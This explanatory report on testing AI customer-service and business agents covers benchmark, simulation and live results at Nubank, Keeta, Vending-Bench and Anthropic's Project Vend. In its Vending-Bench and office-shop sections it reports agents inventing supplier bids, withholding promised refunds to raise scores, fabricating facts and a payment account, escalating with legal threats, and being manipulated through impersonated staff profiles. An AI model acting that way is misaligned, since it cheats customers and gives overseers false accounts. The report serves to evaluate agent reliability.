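Shi and colleagues compared several ways of giving agents this information. In one, a search tool returned documents similar in meaning to the agent's query. In another, the documents were stored as files, and the agent explored them with typed commands. In a third, the agent received exactly the documents it needed. The table shows success on a single attempt.

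| Model | Search by meaning | File commands | Handed the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) summarises these results as about 25% when agents have to search and 40% when they are given the right documents. The two figures come from different models, but the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 alone is about the same. For GPT-5.2, it is only 7 points. GPT-5.2 ranks first of the five models when agents have to search and last when they are given the documents, so the better choice for a bank depends on how its harness supplies the rules.

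Agents that had the right documents still failed most of the time, often because the rules interact. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead started both in the order the customer mentioned them.

An agent given the right documents also has an easier task than one that searches well, because people have already removed everything irrelevant. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models succeeded only about 12% of the time, so a bank can't expect to close the gap by giving its agent the whole rulebook.

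Scores have risen since then. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, reported in an update, *τ-knowledge* (2026), that GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% when it could choose among several search methods. In December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were within a point of it. The rise from 25.5% isn't entirely due to better models, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had switched in August to a version that corrected grading errors.

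Changing the agent software can greatly improve success rates without changing the model. Tablan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next, and its success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. But the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times and received the correct actions after each failure. The result is therefore good evidence that it can learn to handle repeated requests, but weaker evidence about new ones. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

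### Repeated attempts at the same task

Huyut ran each case only once for each combination of model and harness, so the results don't show how often an agent would handle the same request differently the next time. The τ-bench results, which cover four attempts at each of 97 tasks, do show this. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of single attempts and passed all four attempts on 20.6% of tasks (its pass^4 score). These rates correspond to 145 successes in 388 attempts, with 20 tasks passed every time. Those 20 tasks account for 80 of the successes, and the other 65 came from tasks the agent also failed at least once. A bank that saw only the single-attempt score would therefore overestimate how many kinds of request it could safely hand over.

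Repeated attempts can also change which system looks better. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on single attempts with file commands than with search by meaning, but its pass^4 was lower with file commands (9.3% versus 13.4%). The gap is only four tasks, so chance could explain it. On a data-analysis benchmark from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the best single-attempt score, while Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^5.

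*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper by researchers at Princeton University, treats consistency as one part of reliability, alongside predictability, robustness and safety. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions, so an agent that always fails a task is consistent, although its pass^k is zero. A predictable agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. Robustness concerns how well an agent handles changed conditions, and safety concerns how severe its failures are.

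Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination, and one can change without the other. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it will complete than about those it will fail. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, reports 80% confidence on each, and succeeds on 80. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank choose which 20 requests to send to a human.

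Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that accuracy rose steadily across models released over 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve overall and sometimes got worse. Reliability rose moderately on highly structured tasks but barely on open-ended ones, which is a reason to doubt that gains on a tightly controlled benchmark will carry over to a live service.

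The newest models broke rules less often, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Some apparent failures came from grading errors in the benchmark, since safety scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed the affected tasks.

Reliability scores also vary with the tasks. Princeton University's *Agent*, a profile of GPT-5.5, gives the model a consistency score of 0.61 out of 1 on one benchmark and 0.84 on another.

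### Testing again after a change of harness

A compliance score describes a model in a particular harness, so a bank that changes the harness needs new evidence even if it keeps the model. Published scores also depend on the harness. The UK AI Security Institute distributes a version of the τ-bench banking test with several ways of supplying the documents, and a score means little unless the tester reports which one they used. Banks may not get guidance on this from regulators. Huyut notes that US guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

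Some of the old evidence remains useful. In Huyut's test, the date errors appeared in all five harnesses, so a bank should expect them to persist after a change of harness that doesn't address them. In every harness where Huyut tested for it, agents also very rarely skipped a required step, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. Model rankings and exact violation rates are much less safe to carry over.

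The most efficient new test is to run the same cases in the old and new harnesses and compare the results case by case, using the record of actions instead of the conversation. The test needs enough cases to detect a difference. Huyut's comparison of the reviewer with the tool loop covered 624 pairs across four models. A bank testing one model on 156 cases might find 6 violations that occurred only in the old harness and 1 that occurred only in the new one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the bank could miss an improvement or deterioration as large as the reviewer's improvement.

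## A bank's card-service agent in simulation and with live customers

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, runs new versions of its card-service agent through simulated conversations before deciding whether to try them on customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and compares some of the simulated results with results from live service.

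The study covers two customer-support agents. Card Delivery helped customers whose new card hadn't arrived. Card Management replaced it and handles a wider range of card requests.

### From simulation to a live test

Nubank's developers start with a hypothesis about a change, for example that a revised prompt will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. They decide in advance what result would justify an A/B test with real customers. Then they run the current agent and the revised one in the same simulator, with the same mix of requests, and score both the same way. If the revised agent meets the criterion, it can go into the A/B test. If it doesn't, the developers rethink the change. They use the A/B test to settle small or unclear differences.

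The simulator, Snowglobe, is a commercial product from Guardrails AI. Developers must give it a description of the agent and its tools, and can also add past conversations. It uses these to generate simulated customers, each with a problem, a writing style and a rough plan for the conversation. As in τ-bench, a language model writes the customers' messages.

The agent chooses which tools to use, but Snowglobe intercepts any call that could read or change customer records before it reaches the bank's systems. It returns an invented result in the right format, a practice developers call mocking. For example, if the agent looks up a delivery, it gets a made-up tracking status, and a second lookup should return the same status. The conversation ends when the customer has reached her goal, when the goal seems out of reach, or when the conversation hits a limit.

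### Four versions that had already served customers

To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions of Card Delivery. A language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Nubank study, found that four of these checks agreed with the bank's specialists 73–89% of the time.

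The researchers also built a simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another invented the tool results. It had the same kinds of background information and the same mix of scenarios as Snowglobe. The table shows the average failure rate across the five checks, so lower is better.

| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
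| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified version 4 as the best and version 2 as the worst, but it put versions 1 and 3 in the wrong order. The correlation between its failure rates and the real ones was 0.74. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every possible pair. Four versions make six pairs, and five of them are in the same order in both rankings, so

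τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Four versions are too few to prove much. Of the 24 possible rankings, one matches the real ranking exactly and three get a single pair wrong, so a random ranking would do at least as well as Snowglobe 17% of the time. It would get both the best and the worst version right 8% of the time. The correlation is no stronger as evidence. If the scores are normally distributed, two unrelated sets of four would have a correlation of 0.74 or higher about 13% of the time.

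Alcobaça and colleagues also resampled the conversations many times to see how stable the ranking was. Version 4 ranked best in Snowglobe in 97% of the resamples, and version 2 ranked worst in all of them, so generating more conversations with these four versions probably wouldn't change which ranked best and worst. But resampling can't show whether Snowglobe would rank a fifth version correctly.

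Snowglobe was much worse at predicting the size of the differences. In simulation, version 2 failed 22.5 points more often than version 1, but with real customers the difference was only 2.9 points. Versions 1 and 3 were nearly tied in simulation, but version 3 was 4.5 points better than version 1 in real conversations.

The simpler simulator ranked version 4 worst by a narrow margin, and its ranking matched the real one on only two of six pairs (τ = −0.33). A team that relied on it could have kept version 4, its best version, from customers. The two simulators differ in how they plan conversations, create customers and keep tool results consistent, so it is unclear which of Snowglobe's features explains its better result. Two of the study's sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe, and the other fourteen work for Nubank, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

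The real and simulated failure rates both come from a language model's judgments, so their agreement doesn't show that customers would rank the versions the same way. For more direct evidence, Gupta and colleagues plotted the change in failure rate against the change in customer satisfaction for successive versions of Card Delivery. Two versions that cut failures by about 20–25 points had the largest gains in satisfaction, while one that barely reduced failures barely changed satisfaction. They call the correlation strong but don't give a figure. They had used the failure rates to drop weak versions before the live tests, so the plot can't show whether customers would have disliked those versions too.

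### Wordier customers and longer conversations

The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones, a fault they share with the simulators in the τ-bench studies.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Snowglobe |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words in total | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words in total | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| At most two turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
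| At least six turns | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| Median number of turns | 3 | 6 |

The gap in turns would probably be larger without the limit on simulated conversations. A quarter of them had exactly eight customer turns and none had more, so the limit probably cut many of them short.

Seven specialists also read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were therefore fairly convincing in individual conversations, even though their messages were much too long overall.

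As with τ-bench, this mismatch could distort the ranking of versions that differ in how well they ask questions. The agent's replies also influence what the customer writes next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that simulations and A/B tests therefore generate separate sets of messages, which may differ even when the agent is the same.

### The results with live customers

For Card Management, the developers hypothesized that they could reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version made such transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three of the four revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the last did better, at 16.0%. If each rate comes from 250 conversations, as in the Card Delivery comparison, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6.4 points between the first and last versions about 7% of the time.

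Nubank then ran an A/B test of Card Management against Card Delivery. In a later test, it replaced Card Management's model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model the bank can run itself. The table shows the differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Live comparison | Self-service rate (percentage points) | Satisfaction score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management vs Card Delivery | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) |
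| Qwen3.5 vs GPT-5.2 in Card Management | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished their case with the agent and didn't ask for a human. The satisfaction score comes from a survey that asks customers whether they would recommend the service. It is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

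A firm needs to measure both customer satisfaction and the self-service rate because it can improve one at the expense of the other. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases to humans, which lowers the self-service rate. Card Management improved on both measures. Switching to Qwen3.5 raised the self-service rate with no statistically significant change in satisfaction, although the interval includes a loss of up to 4 points.

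Before choosing Qwen3.5, the team tested 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The table shows failure rates for GPT-5.2 and for Qwen3.5 with reasoning turned on, before the team adapted the prompt to Qwen3.5.

| Failure in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right details from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Deciding whether to reissue a card | 25.2% | 25.4% |
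| Retrieving the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

In simulation, Qwen3.5 looked promising but was clearly weak at retrieving information. The developers reduced this weakness by changing the prompt before any customer used the new model. The simulations also showed that one setup lacked the software for reading the model's tool calls, which would have been damaging to discover in live service.

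### How much of the improvement came from simulation

The first A/B test is good evidence that customers were better off with Card Management than with Card Delivery. But it doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the two agents also differ in the range of requests they handle. A better test would have compared the first version of Card Management with the final one on live customers, since simulation guided the revisions between them.

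Gupta and colleagues report nearly the same gains for Card Management (38.3 points in satisfaction and 4.8 in self-service) and present them as support for a broader method that includes modular prompts, human-checked scoring and offline tests. The figures may come from the same live test, measured on a different date. If so, we can't tell from them how much each part of the method contributed.

The results also leave the size of the gain uncertain. Card Delivery's satisfaction score was 10 points below that of the bank's expert human staff, and Card Management's was 1.1 points below. If the staff scored the same in both areas, Card Management would be only about 9 points better than Card Delivery, not 37. The staff's scores may differ between the two areas. The A/B test may also have given Card Delivery requests it was never built to handle, which would have made its successor look especially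 good.

Replacing GPT-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because the agent had the same job before and after. But the study reports live results for only one of the alternatives, so it can't show that the option chosen in simulation was the best.

Nubank also developed new versions faster with simulation, taking 4.4 days per version for Card Management compared with 21.2 for Card Delivery. Simulation probably helped, because simulating 100 conversations took less than ten minutes on average. But Card Management started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools, so reusing them may explain some of the time saved.

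The mocked tools left other risks untested. When an agent orders a replacement card in simulation, Snowglobe returns a plausible confirmation. In live service, the bank's system might respond slowly, reject the order, or create a duplicate if the agent retries. Gupta and colleagues recommend building tools so that a repeated call has no additional effect, but a simulation with mocked tools can't show whether the bank's engineers did this correctly. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the bank's own systems, their delays, or lasting changes to records.

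### A food-delivery agent whose scores and ratings disagreed

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also compares offline tests with live service, for a customer-service agent at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, which it repeatedly retrained using the model's failures in live service. Six versions each served some customers in seven regions while GPT-5.4 served the rest.

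Before a version went live, the researchers ran it on 559 simulated cases. Unlike Snowglobe, their simulator keeps a record of the state of each order, and only valid actions can change it. An agent therefore can't pass by claiming to have issued a refund that it never issued. A separate inspection by language models looked for other faults in the same conversations, such as poor service or breaches of policy. The researchers combined the two results:

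combined score = (percentage of cases passed + 100 − percentage with a confirmed fault) / 2.

A new version can replace the current one only if its combined score is at least as high, a live comparison with GPT-5.4 supports the change, and a person approves it. In the table, live satisfaction is the percentage of four- and five-star ratings, shown as the difference from GPT-5.4 over the same period.

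| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed faults | Combined score | Live satisfaction vs GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The combined score rose with every version. Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 fell after the first update, then improved until the last two versions were about level with GPT-5.4. Ranking the six versions by combined score and by live satisfaction gives the same order for 13 of the 15 pairs (Kendall's τ = 0.73). A random ranking would match the score ranking at least this closely 2.8% of the time (20 of 720 possible rankings).

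This is stronger than Nubank's rank agreement, but it has a different weakness. Both measures generally improved over time, and any two measures that do so will rank the versions similarly, even if neither helps predict the other. The researchers also changed the agent's harness between versions.

The disagreement over the first update is uncertain too. The reported significance test for V0 implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's result is about as uncertain, the 3.45-point fall from V0 to V1 is only 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

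The offline scores poorly predicted how each version would compare with GPT-5.4 with live customers. GPT-5.4 had confirmed faults in 4.60% of the simulated cases. V1 had slightly fewer, at 4.35%, but was 8 points behind in live satisfaction. V5 had less than half as many faults as GPT-5.4, yet its small lead with customers was not statistically significant. The percentage of cases passed was also a weak predictor by itself, agreeing with the live ranking on only 9 of the 15 pairs.

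The offline tests were more useful for catching badly broken models. One alternative training method produced a model that handed every conversation to a human almost immediately. Its fault rate was only 1.88%, because such short conversations gave it few chances to make mistakes, but it passed just 15.1% of the cases. Another method produced a model that made tool calls continuously, and a single test case was enough to reveal the problem.

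Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. Most of the researchers work for the company or are affiliated with it, so this system also needs independent testing.

### Choosing what to test live

Both firms use simulation to choose which versions to try on customers. This is a more modest use than predicting how many customers a version will satisfy, and the evidence supports it better. A version that looks good in simulation still has to succeed in the live test, so a wrong estimate of its success rate does limited harm.

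Even an unreliable screen can eliminate many live tests. Suppose a bank has 20 possible new versions of its agent, and 4 are better than the current one. The screen passes 3 of those 4 and also 4 of the other 16. The bank then tests 7 versions on customers instead of 20, and 3 of the 7 are improvements. It misses one good version, but that may be acceptable because fewer customers are exposed to bad ones.

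Predicting live effects is harder. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used simulated Amazon customers to reproduce 67 past comparisons of marketing material. The simulation greatly exaggerated the effects on click rates. Adjusting the simulation with data on customers' earlier behaviour removed most of this error in the 16 comparisons where they tried it. *UserArena* (2026) compared several simulators of online shoppers with a live A/B test, and the closest one underestimated the effect by 28.7%.

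Hut and Masoero's simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the comparisons, but it tended to predict improvements, and always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%. They conclude that this isn't clear evidence that the simulation could distinguish good changes from bad ones. The result may not apply to Nubank, because clicking on an advertisement is very different from talking about a missing card. But it shows that a bank should compare its simulation with simple guesses before relying on it to screen changes.

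Neither Nubank nor Keeta reports how rejected versions performed with customers, so it is unclear how many good versions they rejected. A bank could estimate this by giving a small share of live traffic to a few rejected versions, chosen at random after excluding any with dangerous faults. Nubank already starts new versions at about 1% of traffic. If the rejected versions did as well with customers as those that passed, the simulation would be reducing the number of live tests without improving the choice of which versions to test.

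## A simulated vending business and a real shop

Nubank's simulated conversations lasted at most eight customer turns. An agent that runs a business has to keep working for months, and one bad order can tie up its money for weeks. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has studied this kind of long-running work with a simulated vending machine and real shops.

### The simulated business

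Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds products through a search engine, emails wholesalers, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula takes the place of the shoppers:

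daily sales of an item = usual sales × effect of its price × effects of weekday, season and weather × effect of the variety on offer.

The software adds random variation and caps sales at the stock in the machine. The simulated shoppers respond to prices but can't ask for a discount.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Because the limit is on messages, runs cover different numbers of days, and one o3-mini run reached day 222. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours.

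| Who ran the business | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs. The other two ended with $500 or less, so the three successful runs must have averaged at least $3,370.

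The lowest scores understate some failures. Sonnet's $476 is what remains of $500 after 12 daily fees and no sales. In four of its five runs, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within days without selling anything, yet it finished well above GPT-4o, which sold almost three times as many items. As with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, an agent can get a respectable score while hardly doing the task. Final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending simulation, also tracks how agents handle individual sites.

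### How long runs broke down

Most failures started with the same small mistake about delivery times. A wholesaler confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. The agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of that date, but the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have checked again that evening, but many of the agents never recovered from the error.

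In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent announced that it was closing the business. It then noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a wholesaler had kept its money and threatened legal action on one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once, after hundreds of messages, when it noticed that the delivery email had arrived after its attempt to restock.

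More steps mostly helped agents on the short computer tasks that Lai and colleagues studied. In the vending simulation, however, agents used their tools less as the days passed, and each model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether a full memory explained this. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

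The researchers make the fairly limited claim that a full memory can't be the only cause. With nine models, a correlation of 0.167 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so memory could still contribute. The cases in which sales stopped long before the memory filled support the claim better than the correlation does.

### Current results

*Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year. It adds wholesalers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A slide in Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) lists 2,000 turns for a run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed.

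In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,182, TechFeed reported. This is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models but showed none of their deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier behaviour.

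That behaviour included cheating customers. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic attributes the $11,182 to the version with several competing agents, but TechFeed reports that Opus 5 made about $7,000 there and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol. In either version, withholding a refund raises an agent's score, so a higher balance doesn't necessarily mean better management.

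### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office and consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the supply side was still partly simulated.

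The shop lost money, most of all on metal cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Customers soon found that they could talk the price down. The agent handed out discount codes, reduced prices after quoting them, and gave away items including crisps and a metal cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

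It also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. A customer persuaded one agent to rate each buyer's trust and business value in every message, and it seemed to give these ratings more weight than profit. During a later "happy hour", the same agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and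 listed a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

Customers also exploited the harness. The agents saw only display names, so some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a human had to approve every purchase.

### The second phase

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, for which Anthropic changed many things at once. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. The agent got a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and payment links so it could collect money before ordering. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second agent made branded merchandise, and a third acted as chief executive.

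Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required price checks one of the most effective changes. The AI chief executive probably helped less. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, which is unsurprising because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

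Part of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic notes that its staff had tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague explained that US law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and the agent then announced that an employee had won the job.

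Anthropic ran a harder test by letting reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the arrangements from both phases in their newsroom. Futurism describes a trial with a shopkeeper, a chief executive and $1,000, in which the shop ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a description of the reporters manipulating the agent until it gave away its entire stock. The chief executive was added in the second phase, so the shop failed even with at least some of the improvements in place.

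### A larger shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games. Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed the shop with a budget of $100,000. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs formally employs the two workers, so their pay doesn't depend on the agent.

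Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day but got a worker to come in at the last minute. *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (Resident, 2026) also reports missing price tags, repeated orders of too many candles, and a claim by Luna that it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By September, a visiting journalist found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

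Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported brisk business after two weeks, but a new café run by an AI may attract many people who come only once.

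### Which errors the simulation predicted

The table combines both versions of the simulation and all the real shops.

| Error | Simulation | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging deliveries | Started most of the early collapses | Delivery promises too optimistic, but no reported collapse |
| Escalating after a setback | Legal threats, a report to the FBI | Messages about a "nuclear" payment crisis |
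| Abandoning the business | Several models | None reported |
| Poor stock decisions | New orders while goods sat in storage | Too many candles, eggs without a stove |
| Prices too low | GPT-4o mini | Metal cubes sold below cost |
| Giving in to bargaining | Impossible in the first version | Frequent |
| Trusting false identities or claims of authority | Impossible for shoppers in the first version | A copied profile, an invented vote |
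| Inventing facts | Supplier bids, to gain money | Staff, tools and a payment account, mostly to satisfy customers |
| Cheating customers of refunds, fixing prices | Several recent Claude models | None reported |

The simulation was a useful warning about escalation, because an ordinary delay set off a long series of useless messages both there and in a real office. When Andon Labs' staff didn't respond for a while as customers in the office asked for refunds, the chief executive agent filled its notes with predictions of total destruction.

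No real shop is known to have stopped working the way the simulated ones did. This may be because people were there to help. In the simulation, a stuck agent kept receiving the same automatic reminder, whereas in the offices, staff and customers explained what had gone wrong. The first phase of Project Vend may also have been too short for such a failure to appear, since it lasted about a month and Sonnet's simulated business stopped selling after 102 days on average. The model in the office was also newer, so it might have been better at reading delivery emails.

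The first simulation missed the costliest weakness in the office shop, which was the agent's tendency to give in to customers, because it modeled customers with a formula and they couldn't bargain. A simulation can include such pressure, as the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues examined do. But when customers in *Vending-Bench 2* demanded refunds, recent agents showed the opposite fault and refused to pay what they owed. A firm that relied on those results might guard against withheld refunds and still deploy an agent that gives away stock.

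It is unclear why the agents were generous in the offices but ruthless in the simulation, because several differences could each explain it. The office shops with reported giveaways used older models than the simulated agents that withheld refunds, and had different instructions and tools. They also served real colleagues, and staff watched many of the conversations and could intervene.

Project Vend's one shop counts as a single observation. Its hundreds of conversations aren't independent trials, because each depends on the stock, cash and habits left by earlier ones. If Sonnet's five simulated runs are typical, a single run has about a two-in-five chance of failing to make money, even though the average run quadruples the starting money. The other machines make it much more credible that agents give in to pressure, because several models did so in several offices. But the same company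 built all the machines, and most of the customers worked in technology and enjoyed playing tricks. The model and the harness also changed between the simulation and the first phase, and again before the second, so we can't tell from the profits how much either contributed.

A fairer comparison would use the same model, instructions and tools in the simulation and in several shops, with the same rules about when people may intervene. A bank could do this on a small scale with an agent that looks after clients for months. It could pay testers to return week after week and press for fee waivers or riskier investments than their profiles allow, then have simulated clients make the same demands. The bank should add new testers regularly, because the old ones may lose interest and push less, which would make the agent seem to have become better at refusing.

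## Testing financial AI on real customers before full release

Paid testers can test an agent week after week, but they aren't risking their own savings. To find out how it performs with people who are risking theirs, a firm has to let some real customers use it before full release. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, has run a programme called AI Live Testing for such tests since autumn 2025.

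### How AI Live Testing works

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires an applicant to have a working prototype that it plans to deploy within a few months. The applicant must have identified the system's risks and run some tests, and it must show how it would test for those risks with live customers. If the service is a regulated activity, the FCA expects the firm to already have permission for it.

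The firm and the FCA first discuss what the system is for and how it could cause harm, then check whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical support. The firm then lets real customers use the system, monitors the results and evaluates them with the FCA. Each group of firms takes about six months to complete the process.

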